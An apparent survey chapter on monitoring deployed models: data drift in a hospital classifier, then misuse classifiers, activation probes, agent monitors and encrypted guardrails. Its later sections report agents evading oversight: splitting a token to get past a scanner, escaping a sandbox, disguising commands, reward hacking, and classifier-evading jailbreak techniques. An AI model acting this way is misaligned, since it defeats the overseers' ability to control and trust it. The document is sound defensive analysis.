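#### Large samples and small differences

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on the exact ages, without groups. For every age, it compares the share of patients at or below that age in the two samples, F(recent) and F(reference), and takes the largest gap:

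D = max |F(recent) − F(reference)|

In the example, 50% of the reference patients and 40% of the recent ones were under 50, so D is at least 0.1. With n patients in one sample and m in the other, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m).

| Patients in each sample | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| 200 | 13.6 percentage points |
| 500 | 8.6 percentage points |
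| 10,000 | 1.9 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 0.6 percentage points |

The test would therefore miss a ten-point gap with 200 patients in each sample but detect it with 500. With 100,000, it would raise an alarm over a difference of less than one point, which would hardly affect the predictions. Statistical significance shows only that a change is probably real, so the hospital also needs to know how large the change is and whether it affects accuracy.

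#### Testing forty inputs every day

If the hospital tests each of the forty inputs daily at the 5% level, it should expect two false alarms a day even when nothing has changed. If the inputs are independent, there is an 87% chance of at least one. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* reports the same problem with 22 inputs, where occasional alerts appeared before any drift began and didn't correspond to its size.

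The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.125% per input. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5% a day, so false alarms would occur on at most about 18 days a year on average, but it also makes real changes harder to detect. Weekly tests would give fewer false alarms and larger samples, but would detect changes later.

#### Changes in combinations

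Testing each input variable separately can miss a change in how the variables combine. For example, the hospital could have the same number of elderly patients and the same number of patients with kidney disease as before, but far more elderly patients with kidney disease.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole patient records. It uses the same similarity calculation that *Model Equality Testing* applied to model answers. A common measure of similarity is exp(−d² / (2σ²)), where d is the distance between two patients' records and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

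Comparing every patient with every other takes a lot of computation. Tan and colleagues at American Express split the data into batches and compare only matching batches. For 5,000 records in 50 batches of 100, this cuts the comparisons per group from about 25 million to 500,000. Their method also avoids the usual step of repeating the whole calculation on many random regroupings. They tested it on simulated data, so the results don't yet show how well drift monitoring works at a bank.

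### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes arrive

Drift statistics measure how much the data has changed, not how many predictions are wrong. Several methods try to estimate accuracy without waiting for outcomes, and each depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same.

#### Using the model's own confidence

Suppose the classifier gives four patients readmission risks of 90%, 80%, 30% and 10%, and predicts readmission whenever the risk is above 50%. If these risks are right, its four predictions have a 90%, 80%, 70% and 90% chance of being correct. The expected accuracy is the average, 82.5%.

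*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces MOVAL, a tool that makes estimates of this kind from several types of confidence score. The estimates were stable in most of the scenarios tested. These methods rely on the model's confidence still being calibrated, and concept drift can make it miscalibrated. For example, if the nurses' phone calls halve every patient's risk, the true accuracy for these four patients falls to 66%, but the estimate stays at 82.5%.

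#### Reweighting old results

Importance weighting starts from earlier patients whose outcomes the hospital knows. It gives each patient a weight equal to p(x) today divided by p(x) in the reference period. In the age example, the weights are 0.8 for the youngest group, 1 for the middle and 1.5 for the oldest. If the classifier's error rates in those groups were 5%, 10% and 20%, its overall error rate would rise from 9.5% to 11%.

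This calculation is correct only if p(y given x) has stayed the same, an assumption that *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as common to performance-estimation methods. The old data must also include patients like the new ones. If the hospital has never treated children before, reweighting its adult records cannot show how well the classifier works on children.

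#### Disagreement between models

Several models can fit the same training data equally well and still disagree about an unfamiliar patient. A rise in disagreement therefore suggests that the training data gives little guidance about the new patients. D3M, the monitor that Nguyen and colleagues designed, applies this idea in three steps:

1. **Train.** The last layer of the model learns a range of plausible scores for each patient instead of a single score. The average gives the ordinary prediction.
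2. **Calibrate.** The monitor draws a sample of patients from data kept out of training. It generates many alternative sets of predictions from the plausible scores, and calculates how often each set differs from the ordinary predictions. It records the highest rate of disagreement, then repeats this with many other samples.
3. **Deploy.** The monitor does the same calculation for a batch of new patients. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement is greater than nearly all the values from calibration, for example greater than 90% of them.

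The monitor doesn't need outcomes for the new patients. It also doesn't need the training data after calibration, so a vendor could install it at a hospital without handing over other patients' records. With a 90% cut-off, though, a daily check would give about three false alarms a month.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets in which the shift was known to reduce accuracy. The table shows the percentage of harmful shifts detected with batches of 10, 20 and 50 cases. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and extra training during monitoring.

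| Dataset | D3M: 10 / 20 / 50 cases | Detectron: 10 / 20 / 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, across hospitals | 38 / 25 / 69 | 24 / 57 / 82 |
| CIFAR-10.1, everyday images | 40 / 45 / 74 | 37 / 54 / 83 |
| Camelyon17, tissue images across hospitals | 89 / 93 / 99 | 97 / 100 / 96 |

The heart-disease results come from the setting most like the hospital's, and they are not very reassuring. D3M detected fewer shifts with 20 patients than with 10, and with 50 patients its results had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. No method was best in every case. A simpler test, which trains a classifier to distinguish old data from new, detected 98% of the heart-disease shifts with 50 patients but only 4% of the CIFAR shifts.

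D3M did better on the hospital records described earlier. It raised few false alarms during the harmless changes after 2018. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data. The model's performance clearly fell, and D3M detected the drop. The other methods also detected this shift, so D3M's main advantage was ignoring harmless changes.

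The mathematical guarantees for D3M apply to an idealised version with two possible outcomes, and only if p(y given x) hasn't changed. Nguyen and colleagues also identify a way the method can fail without concept drift. If the original model is poorly trained, alternative models may already disagree with it so much on familiar patients that a harmful shift adds no further disagreement. The detection rate can then be about as low as the false-alarm rate, however many new patients the monitor examines.

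### Why outcomes are indispensable

No label-free method can detect every change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose exactly the same kinds of patients arrive in June as in May, but the nurses' phone calls have halved readmissions. The classifier hasn't changed, so it gives the same predictions for the same inputs. A monitor that receives only inputs and predictions has no information that could distinguish June from May:

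P(alarm after the change) = P(alarm without the change)

If the monitor raises false alarms 5% of the time, it will raise an alarm just as often when this change occurs. Adding patients or improving the algorithm can't help, because the missing information is in the outcomes.

Tan and colleagues say that, without labels, a monitor can detect only changes that also affect the inputs. Tziouvaras and colleagues tested label-free detectors on wireless networks, and the detectors scored well, between 0.80 and 1.00 on a combined measure of precision and recall. This is compatible with the limit Tan and colleagues describe, because the new categories that appeared in the tests changed the inputs as well as their relation to the answers.

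The hospital can partly make up for this by telling whoever runs the monitor about new treatments, discharge rules and follow-up programmes, but it still needs outcomes to measure their effect. A random sample is often enough. With about 140 outcomes, the hospital could estimate an accuracy of around 90% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

#### When outcomes mislead

Outcomes can be incomplete as well as late. A bank that uses a model to approve loans learns only whether approved customers repay. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) study this problem, known as selective labels, together with input drift. Using intensive-care records, they found that correcting for both gave better estimates of a model's error than correcting for either alone. Their method assumes that the recorded features explain which outcomes are available. At a bank, its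 estimates could be wrong if loan officers relied on unrecorded impressions from interviews.

Predictions can also change the outcomes. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) points out that clinicians act on a warning to prevent what it predicts, which distorts the data for judging the model. Suppose the classifier correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of returning, and nurses phone only these patients. If the calls prevent half of the readmissions, 20 patients return instead of 40, and the classifier appears to have overstated the risk. Retraining it on these outcomes could lead it to give such patients a lower risk, and the nurses might then stop calling them. The hospital should therefore record who received a call and account for this when measuring accuracy.

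If an AI system reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, the usual audits of disagreements between the two are no longer possible. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the system classifies as normal. This is a good solution because it costs relatively little and does not depend on anyone noticing a mistake first.

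### What happened in hospitals

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The usual measure of such a model, AUROC, is the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites.

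Independent studies found much worse results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports a combined AUROC of 0.65 across 922,754 cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases at standard settings, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

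These figures don't show that the model deteriorated over time. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest that it may have had problems from the start, including the use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors often prescribe them because they already suspect an infection. A drift monitor that used a hospital's own first months as its reference might have found nothing wrong, because the model could have been equally poor throughout. Comparing the model's alerts with actual sepsis cases would have revealed the problem.

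Wong and colleagues tested both the original model and its 2022 replacement in four US health systems, using 227,091 hospital encounters. The new model's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13–26% of the new model's alerts were correct, up from 7–14% for the original. That threshold varied from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, even though each had adjusted the new model to its own patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or receive far too many alerts. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

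*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides more direct evidence about changes over time, from four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their thresholds during the study. The performance of all four diverged from its level before deployment, and calibration often worsened before any detectable loss of discrimination. Missing inputs and delays in data gave earlier warnings than outcomes did. The decline was also more strongly associated with changes in how staff recorded and supplied data than with changes in the patients.

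This is a small observational study, so it can't establish that missing data caused the decline or that most hospitals would see the same pattern. Not every model declines steadily. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration in hospitals* cites a COVID-19 model whose AUROC stayed around 0.70 (range 0.66 to 0.74) for 19 weeks after deployment. The same review reports that only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and that most of those had no continuous drift detection. A hospital with no monitoring should probably track missing values, delays and calibration before trying a method like D3M.

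### The data each check needs

Encryption affects these checks differently because some need complete patient records and others only totals.

| Check | Raw data needed |
|---|---|
| Data-quality rules | Individual input values, with their units and times |
| PSI | The share of patients in each group, now and in the reference period |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | All the values of one input, now and in the reference period |
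| MMD | Complete input records, now and in the reference period |
| Confidence-based estimate | Current predicted probabilities, and old outcomes to check their calibration |
| Importance weighting | Current inputs, and old inputs with their predictions and outcomes |
| D3M | Current inputs, the model's range of plausible scores and the results of calibration |
| Measured accuracy or calibration | Predictions matched to outcomes |

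*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes an earlier monitoring system for medical images. It combines information about how each image was taken, the model's predicted probabilities and a compressed representation of the image.

Under homomorphic encryption, the vendor of the hospital's classifier can't tell whether a glucose value is missing or in the wrong units, but the hospital can check this and run most of the other checks itself. The hospital may lack the vendor's reference data, but for the PSI it needs only the share of patients in each group. D3M is harder to arrange because it uses scores from inside the model, which the vendor may not want to reveal. If the vendor withholds them, it would have to run the monitor itself on data it can't read.

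Measures that protect the model can also make monitoring harder. If the vendor tried to slow copying of the model by returning only "low", "medium" or "high" risk, the hospital could still compare readmission rates across the three categories, but it couldn't tell whether patients with a predicted risk of 20% were now being readmitted 36% of the time.

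## Monitoring misuse and the behaviour of language models and agents

The hospital eventually learns whether each patient came back, but the bank has no single right answer to compare its assistant's replies with. A monitor for misuse or bad behaviour therefore has to judge each case against a policy. A polite, accurate answer to the clerk's overdraft question could still break that policy by revealing another customer's balance.

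Harmful cases are also very rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.999% of the time, so overall accuracy is a useless measure. Reading a thousand random requests would give the provider only about a 1% chance of finding a harmful one.

Some harm is visible only across several requests. *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* (The Next Web) gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may show that the person is preparing a cyberattack.

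Providers therefore combine several checks:

| Layer | What it examines | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier | The request | Before the model answers |
| Answer classifier | The answer so far, sometimes with the request | While the model is writing |
| Activation probe | Values inside the model | While the model is writing |
| Second model | The whole exchange | Before or after the user sees the answer |
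| Action monitor | An agent's commands, tool calls and results | Before or after each action |
| Cross-session analysis | Requests from many sessions or accounts | Usually after the answers have gone out |

All of these checks need plaintext unless they run under encryption. They also work best on problems somebody has already thought of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses a reasoning model to look for unexpected problems by studying how users respond. For example, a clerk might write, "I asked for the balance, not a transfer." This method is much less useful for detecting misuse, since a user who wanted a harmful answer has no reason to complain about getting one.

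### Classifiers on the prompt and the answer

The classifiers are usually small language models trained to score text for harm. The provider blocks a request or answer if its score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents Anthropic's first system of this kind, named after the written rules used to generate its training examples. One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

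In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report later tests at Anthropic in which monitors that read the prompt and the answer separately missed some attacks. An attacker can scatter pieces of a forbidden question through harmless-looking computer code and ask the model to reassemble them, or ask for an answer in metaphors that look innocent to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. Such attacks make the model less capable by varying amounts. One reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 49%, and another reduced it to 32.3%.

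Their solution is an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then checks each new batch of the answer together with the prompt. This took 50% more computation than the separate classifiers because a larger model had to read the answers. To reduce the computation, they screened all traffic with a less demanding classifier first, which sent only about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. The first classifier can be oversensitive because its alarms lead to a second check, not a refusal.

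### Checks on the model's activations

A linear probe multiplies each of the model's intermediate values, called activations, by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. In one example with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

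Training a probe is harder than running one because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score each token as it appears. If two answers begin with the same harmless sentence and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score for that sentence. Cunningham and colleagues instead give the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. They also average the scores over 16 tokens, so a single odd word is less likely to trigger an alarm.

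The best probe was tested on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to get round Claude's safeguards. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a separate small classifier, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Recorded attacks are an easier test than live ones, because the attackers couldn't adapt to the probe.

In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier. The two scores then count almost equally towards the decision.

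Probes can also detect bad behaviour by the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on a task. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal while an agent works.

#### What the figures show

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for attacks that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious attack is one that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

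| System | Computation, with the separate classifiers as 100 | Production requests refused | Serious attacks found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

If the separate classifiers still added about 23.7% to the model's computation, the newest system would add less than 1%. This is a rough estimate, because both the classifiers and the models they protect have changed since 2025.

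The evidence on security is weaker. Testers found one serious attack on the newest system in 198,000 attempts. At the rate found for the two classifiers in sequence, the expected number was about 1.7, so this result doesn't show that the newest system is safer. Nobody found an attack on the newest system that worked for all eight questions. The testers hadn't found one for the two classifiers in sequence either, but experts outside the paid programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

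The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended on 1 January 2026. The trial was a shadow deployment, in which the system recorded its decisions without acting on them. Comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025 exaggerates the newest design's improvement, because the separate classifiers refused only 0.073% of requests in the later comparison. The newest system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

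These results may not carry over to other kinds of misuse. Few people need detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, but attackers and defenders in cybersecurity ask many of the same questions. A classifier for cyberattacks would probably have to block more legitimate work to catch the same share of harmful requests.

### Why a second model reviews the alarms

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of 100 harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. A second check then keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

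| Stage | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the classifier | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |

The second check can be a large language model that compares the whole exchange with the provider's policy. Running it on every request would take a lot of compute, but here it runs on only about one in a thousand.

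This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors. For harmless requests, the assumption is:

P(second alarm given first alarm) = P(second alarm)

The harmless requests that the classifier flags are likely to be those that look most like harmful ones, such as a toxicologist's question about a poison. The second check may misclassify these too. If it kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain, and only 4% of the remaining alarms would be real.

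Using different types of checks helps with this. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two classifiers were more closely correlated than those of a probe and a classifier, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Less correlated checks are not necessarily independent, so a provider should measure the second check's error rates on requests that the first has flagged, rather than multiply error rates from separate tests.

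The second check also can't recover the ten harmful requests that the classifier missed. The provider could run both checks on every request and act on either alarm. If the checks' errors were independent, 0.5% of harmful requests would get past both. If the first check missed every request that the second missed, 5% would get through. The provider would also have about 110,000 false alarms a day, assuming the second check wrongly flags 1% of all harmless requests.

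### Following an agent's actions

An agent's final reply can omit an unsafe action, so the bank needs a log of its assistant's tool calls, their results and the instructions the assistant was following. Many safety controls approve or block one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this approach failed with an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions from the server used for an evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but the model had written in its comments and reasoning that it was trying to get round the scanner.

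In another case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's workplace chat. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which asked for results on the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads everything the agent has done so far in a session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, although the model didn't always behave the same way in the replays.

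OpenAI judged everything the monitor missed to be of low severity, which seems generous in at least one case. The agent issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, and the command had no effect only because it timed out. A monitor should judge such an action by the effects it could have had.

The bank would also have to decide who receives an alert. Alerting the user makes sense when an agent has gone beyond its instructions, but a dishonest clerk could tell the agent to continue, so alerts about payments should go to someone other than the user.

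### Patterns across sessions and accounts

An attacker who fails once can reword the request and try again. If a classifier catches 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the attacker has a 52% chance of getting at least one past it in seven tries. However, the failed attempts trigger several alarms on the same account, and a provider that connects them can detect the repeated attempts.

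Anthropic also examines usage over time because, according to *Covered Models*, some misuse is detectable only across many requests. For its most capable models, the company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default, and automated systems review them. Classifiers also check all traffic as it arrives. According to The Next Web, OpenAI looks for people who repeatedly test its safeguards, coordinate across accounts or present threats as routine research. It also looks for agents that drift from the user's intent and keep acting after someone tells them to stop.

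Combining weak evidence from several requests can be very effective. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per request, a harmless account that sends 20 requests has about a 2% chance of at least one false alarm, but only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of two or more. Two alarms would therefore be strong evidence of misuse if false alarms were spread randomly among users, but some harmless users trigger far more than others. A toxicologist, for example, may ask about poisons every day. To avoid mainly identifying specialists, the provider has to compare each account with others that do similar work.

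Attackers can also spread their requests over several accounts. To link the accounts, the provider needs evidence such as shared payment details, network addresses or unusual wording. This makes monitoring more intrusive, because the provider has to compare many people's activity to find a few attackers.

Goodfire describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. A monitor that follows each agent separately could miss a plan that a large group of agents has divided among its members.

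### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

AI companies use agents for their own programming and research, often with access to valuable code and computers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out a layered system for catching unauthorised behaviour by these agents before it leads to a serious incident:

1. **Activation probes** check values inside the model.
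2. **A model-based reviewer** examines the agent's work.
3. **An investigative agent** looks into suspicious cases.
4. **An automated investigation** follows.
5. **People** respond to what the system has found.

An earlier version of the monitor covered coding agents and gave the reviewing model everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning. Serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. The monitor found agents disguising commands to get past checks, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. It had not detected deliberate sabotage at that stage, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because an agent capable of sabotage might also try to avoid the monitor.

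Critics of this approach object that a company's latest model may be reviewing itself. The reviewer could share the agent's blind spots or, in the worst case, cooperate with it. A company can reduce this risk by having several different models, including older ones, review the same work. Older models may be less likely to cooperate with a new one, but they may also fail to understand what it is doing.

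OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and has people try to defeat the system. The simulated attacks matter because recorded incidents include only behaviour that somebody has already noticed. The company also does not want to give agents an incentive to hide what they do. If training penalised a model whenever a monitor raised an alarm, the model might learn to avoid the alarm and continue the behaviour.

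In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, outside reviewers Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in the system's coverage as it stood on 21 July 2026.

### What monitoring costs

Each check can delay the response. A prompt classifier can delay the first word, and an answer classifier can delay each batch of text. A provider can avoid the delay by showing text before checking it, but the user may then read part of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it. Probes add almost no delay because they use values the model has already computed. The bank could send ordinary answers immediately and hold only payments for a slower review.

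Monitoring long-running agents can take much more computation than checking single answers. If an agent takes 100 steps of equal length and the monitor rereads the whole log after each one, it reads 5,050 steps in total, compared with 100 if it read each step only once. Caching earlier work or checking less often reduces the computation, but less frequent checks give the agent more time to do damage.

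Human review is the most expensive part of the system. If each alarm in the earlier example took five minutes to review, the classifier alone would create about 840 hours of work a day, enough for 105 people working eight-hour days. The second check would cut this to about 15 hours, or two people. If the second check let through 20% of the false alarms, the provider would need about 22 people.

Wrongly refusing requests also harms users. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with 10 million requests a day would refuse 5,000 of them. If only 100 requests were harmful, at least 98% of those refusals would be mistakes. The mistakes would mostly affect people such as chemists and security engineers, some of whom would be refused repeatedly, while most other users would never notice the classifier.

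A false alarm can waste hours if the monitor pauses an agent's job overnight and nobody sees the alert until morning. OpenAI made its first trajectory monitor deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Because payments are hard to reverse, the bank could accept frequent pauses before them, but let the assistant continue with searches while someone reviews the alarm.

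## Running a monitor on data the provider cannot read

The classifiers, probes and agent monitors described so far work on plaintext. A provider that has promised not to read its customers' data can still run some of these checks on encrypted data, or inside a trusted execution environment that releases only short alerts. If it only needs to know how a model performs across many users, it can collect totals without seeing anyone's records.

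### Blocking an answer under encryption

A guardrail is a separate check that blocks or replaces a model's answer. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, run guardrails entirely under CKKS, the homomorphic scheme described earlier. Only the client has the secret key, so the server can't read the guardrail's verdict and then decide what to send. Instead, it combines the answer and a refusal arithmetically:

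Z = gY + (1 − g)R + noise

Y is the model's answer, R is a fixed refusal, and g is the encrypted verdict, close to 1 for a safe request and close to 0 for a harmful one. The server does this separately for each token. It represents a token as a list with a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else, and the client picks the token whose position has the largest value.

CKKS arithmetic is approximate, so g is never exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, the model chose the first, the refusal uses the fourth, and g is 0.01. Without noise, the client would decrypt (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99). Ordinary software would show the refusal, but a dishonest client could see from the 0.01 which token the server had suppressed and recover the rest of the answer the same way.

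The server therefore adds random noise multiplied by 1 − g, which almost disappears when the guardrail accepts a request. In the paper's example, the client gets about (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94). The refusal still has the largest value, but the noise hides the trace of the first token.

A client could weaken this protection by repeating the request. Averaging 10,000 responses would reduce noise of about 0.1 to about 0.001, so a trace of 0.01 would be visible again. A trace ten times smaller would require a hundred times as many requests. The server can't recognise the repeats, because each encryption of the same prompt looks different. The attack works only if the model gives the same answer every time, and it would be very slow at current speeds. Limiting each client's requests would still be a sensible precaution.

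#### Computing the verdict

To get g, the server has to compare a safety score p with a threshold δ. CKKS has no comparison operation, so the server approximates the sign function, which is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones:

g = (1 + sign(p − δ)) / 2

To compare two values, Min and colleagues pass their difference through three polynomials in turn, of degrees 15, 27 and 29. These use four, five and five levels, so one comparison uses 14 of the 17 levels available after bootstrapping. A single polynomial with the same overall degree, 11,745, would also need 14 levels, but roughly seven times as many multiplications.

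Three guardrails were tested with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama Guard is a separate eight-billion-parameter model that checks the prompt. JBShield compares the main model's internal values with patterns typical of harmful prompts. GradSafe calculates how the main model's weights would have to change to make it comply, and compares that change with the pattern for known unsafe prompts. None checks the finished answer, because that check could start only after the model had generated the answer and would add to an already long wait.

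| | No guardrail | Llama Guard | JBShield | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that produced a harmful answer | 11.0% | 7.1% | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| Attacks the guardrail let through | All | 38.7% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| Harmless prompts refused by the guardrail | None | 1.83% | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| Extra GPU memory | None | About 140 GiB | About 5 GiB | About 110 GiB |

The attack figures are averages over six kinds of attack, with 2,215 prompts or conversations in total. The encrypted guardrails gave the same verdicts as the plaintext versions 99.7% of the time, so the poor results come from the guardrails, not the encryption. JBShield blocked almost a quarter of the attacks without reducing the rate of harmful answers, which suggests it stopped only attacks that would have failed anyway. All three guardrails let through at least 98.5% of attacks that spread a harmful request over several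 messages.

None of the guardrails delayed the response, because a second GPU finished the check while the first was still generating a 200-token answer. Llama Guard can also share ciphertexts with the main model and use no extra memory, but the server can then process only eight requests at once instead of 16.

#### The server never learns that it blocked anything

Because g stays encrypted, the provider can't use it to suspend an account or connect failed attempts. The server can't distinguish a user whose last hundred requests were all refused from one who has never been refused. Someone can therefore keep rewording a harmful request, undetected, until a version gets through. The provider also can't tell whether the guardrail has started refusing harmless requests.

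Asking the client to decrypt g and report it wouldn't help, because a dishonest client would always report 1. The server could add up the encrypted values of 1 − g for each account and refuse all requests from that account once the total passed a limit. Checking the total against the limit would require another comparison, and an attacker could start again from zero with a new account. Min and colleagues leave the problem of checking encrypted conversation histories for future work.

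Alternatively, independent servers that hold shares of g can use secure multi-party computation to reveal g to the provider and keep everything else hidden. The provider would then learn one bit per request, which is enough to count an account's failed attempts.

### Letting out only an alert

A monitor inside a trusted execution environment can read the whole exchange in plaintext and send the provider only a safety signal, which is a limited alert, instead of the content. If each alert contains one of 20 categories and one of four severities, there are 80 possible alerts, so each can carry at most log₂ 80, or about 6.3 bits, of information. A random 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, too many to fit in one alert.

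An honest monitor reveals much less on average. If it flags 0.1% of requests, the provider learns less than 0.02 bits per request. But a dishonest monitor could encode data in the categories and severities of its alerts, and could send the card number in nine alerts.

The timing of an alert can carry more information than its contents. If a monitor can send an alert at any second within an hour, the 3,600 possible times can encode another 11.8 bits. Sending alerts in batches at fixed times would prevent this.

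Attestation can show that the monitor ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses developers who advertise a guardrail but skip it. The system runs the agent and an open-source guardrail inside a protected environment on Amazon's cloud, which signs a report covering the guardrail's code, the question and the answer. In tests, users' checks detected every change to the code, the report or the answer.

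The protected system took 25–38% longer to generate responses and run the guardrails, and signing each report took another tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, mainly because the protected environment needs far more memory.

Jin and colleagues caution that proving a guardrail ran does not prove the answer is safe. In their tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 59% of the content it flagged was unsafe. A dishonest developer can also keep testing against the open-source guardrail until a harmful answer gets through.

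#### Could the monitor become a search tool?

Limiting the size of an alert doesn't limit what the monitor looks for. Even a one-bit alert can reveal whether a user has mentioned a particular protest or a secret merger. An operator that can change the monitor's instructions can therefore search every conversation for something new and receive the results as ordinary alerts.

Client-side scanning software runs on a phone or computer and checks material before encryption or after decryption. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), published shortly after Apple proposed using such software to find known images of child sexual abuse, argues that only policy stops it from searching for other material. A government could order the company to add targets, and a bribed employee or an intruder could add them secretly. Users couldn't detect these additions if the list of targets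 had to stay secret.

They give two examples of how such systems can go wrong. In 2009, China began requiring every new PC to have Green Dam, a program advertised as a pornography filter. It also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported matches to the authorities. French and Dutch police took over the update server of EncroChat, a messaging app used by drug dealers, and sent out a version that made messages easy to intercept.

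A monitor on an AI service is less intrusive in one respect than a scanner on a phone, which could search private notes and photographs that the owner never intended to share. The monitor has access only to what people send to the service. Most AI providers can already read their users' requests, so replacing that access with alerts would improve privacy. The objection is much stronger against a service that promises nobody else can read a conversation. Even a one-bit alert would break end-to-end encryption by the strict standard of Knodel and colleagues.

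The provider could publish the monitor's code, but this helps only if the attested fingerprint also covers the written policy, the alert thresholds and the classifier's weights. Otherwise, the provider could load new instructions as data without changing the fingerprint. Reviewers can read a written policy, but they can't easily tell from a classifier's weights whether someone has trained it to react to additional material.

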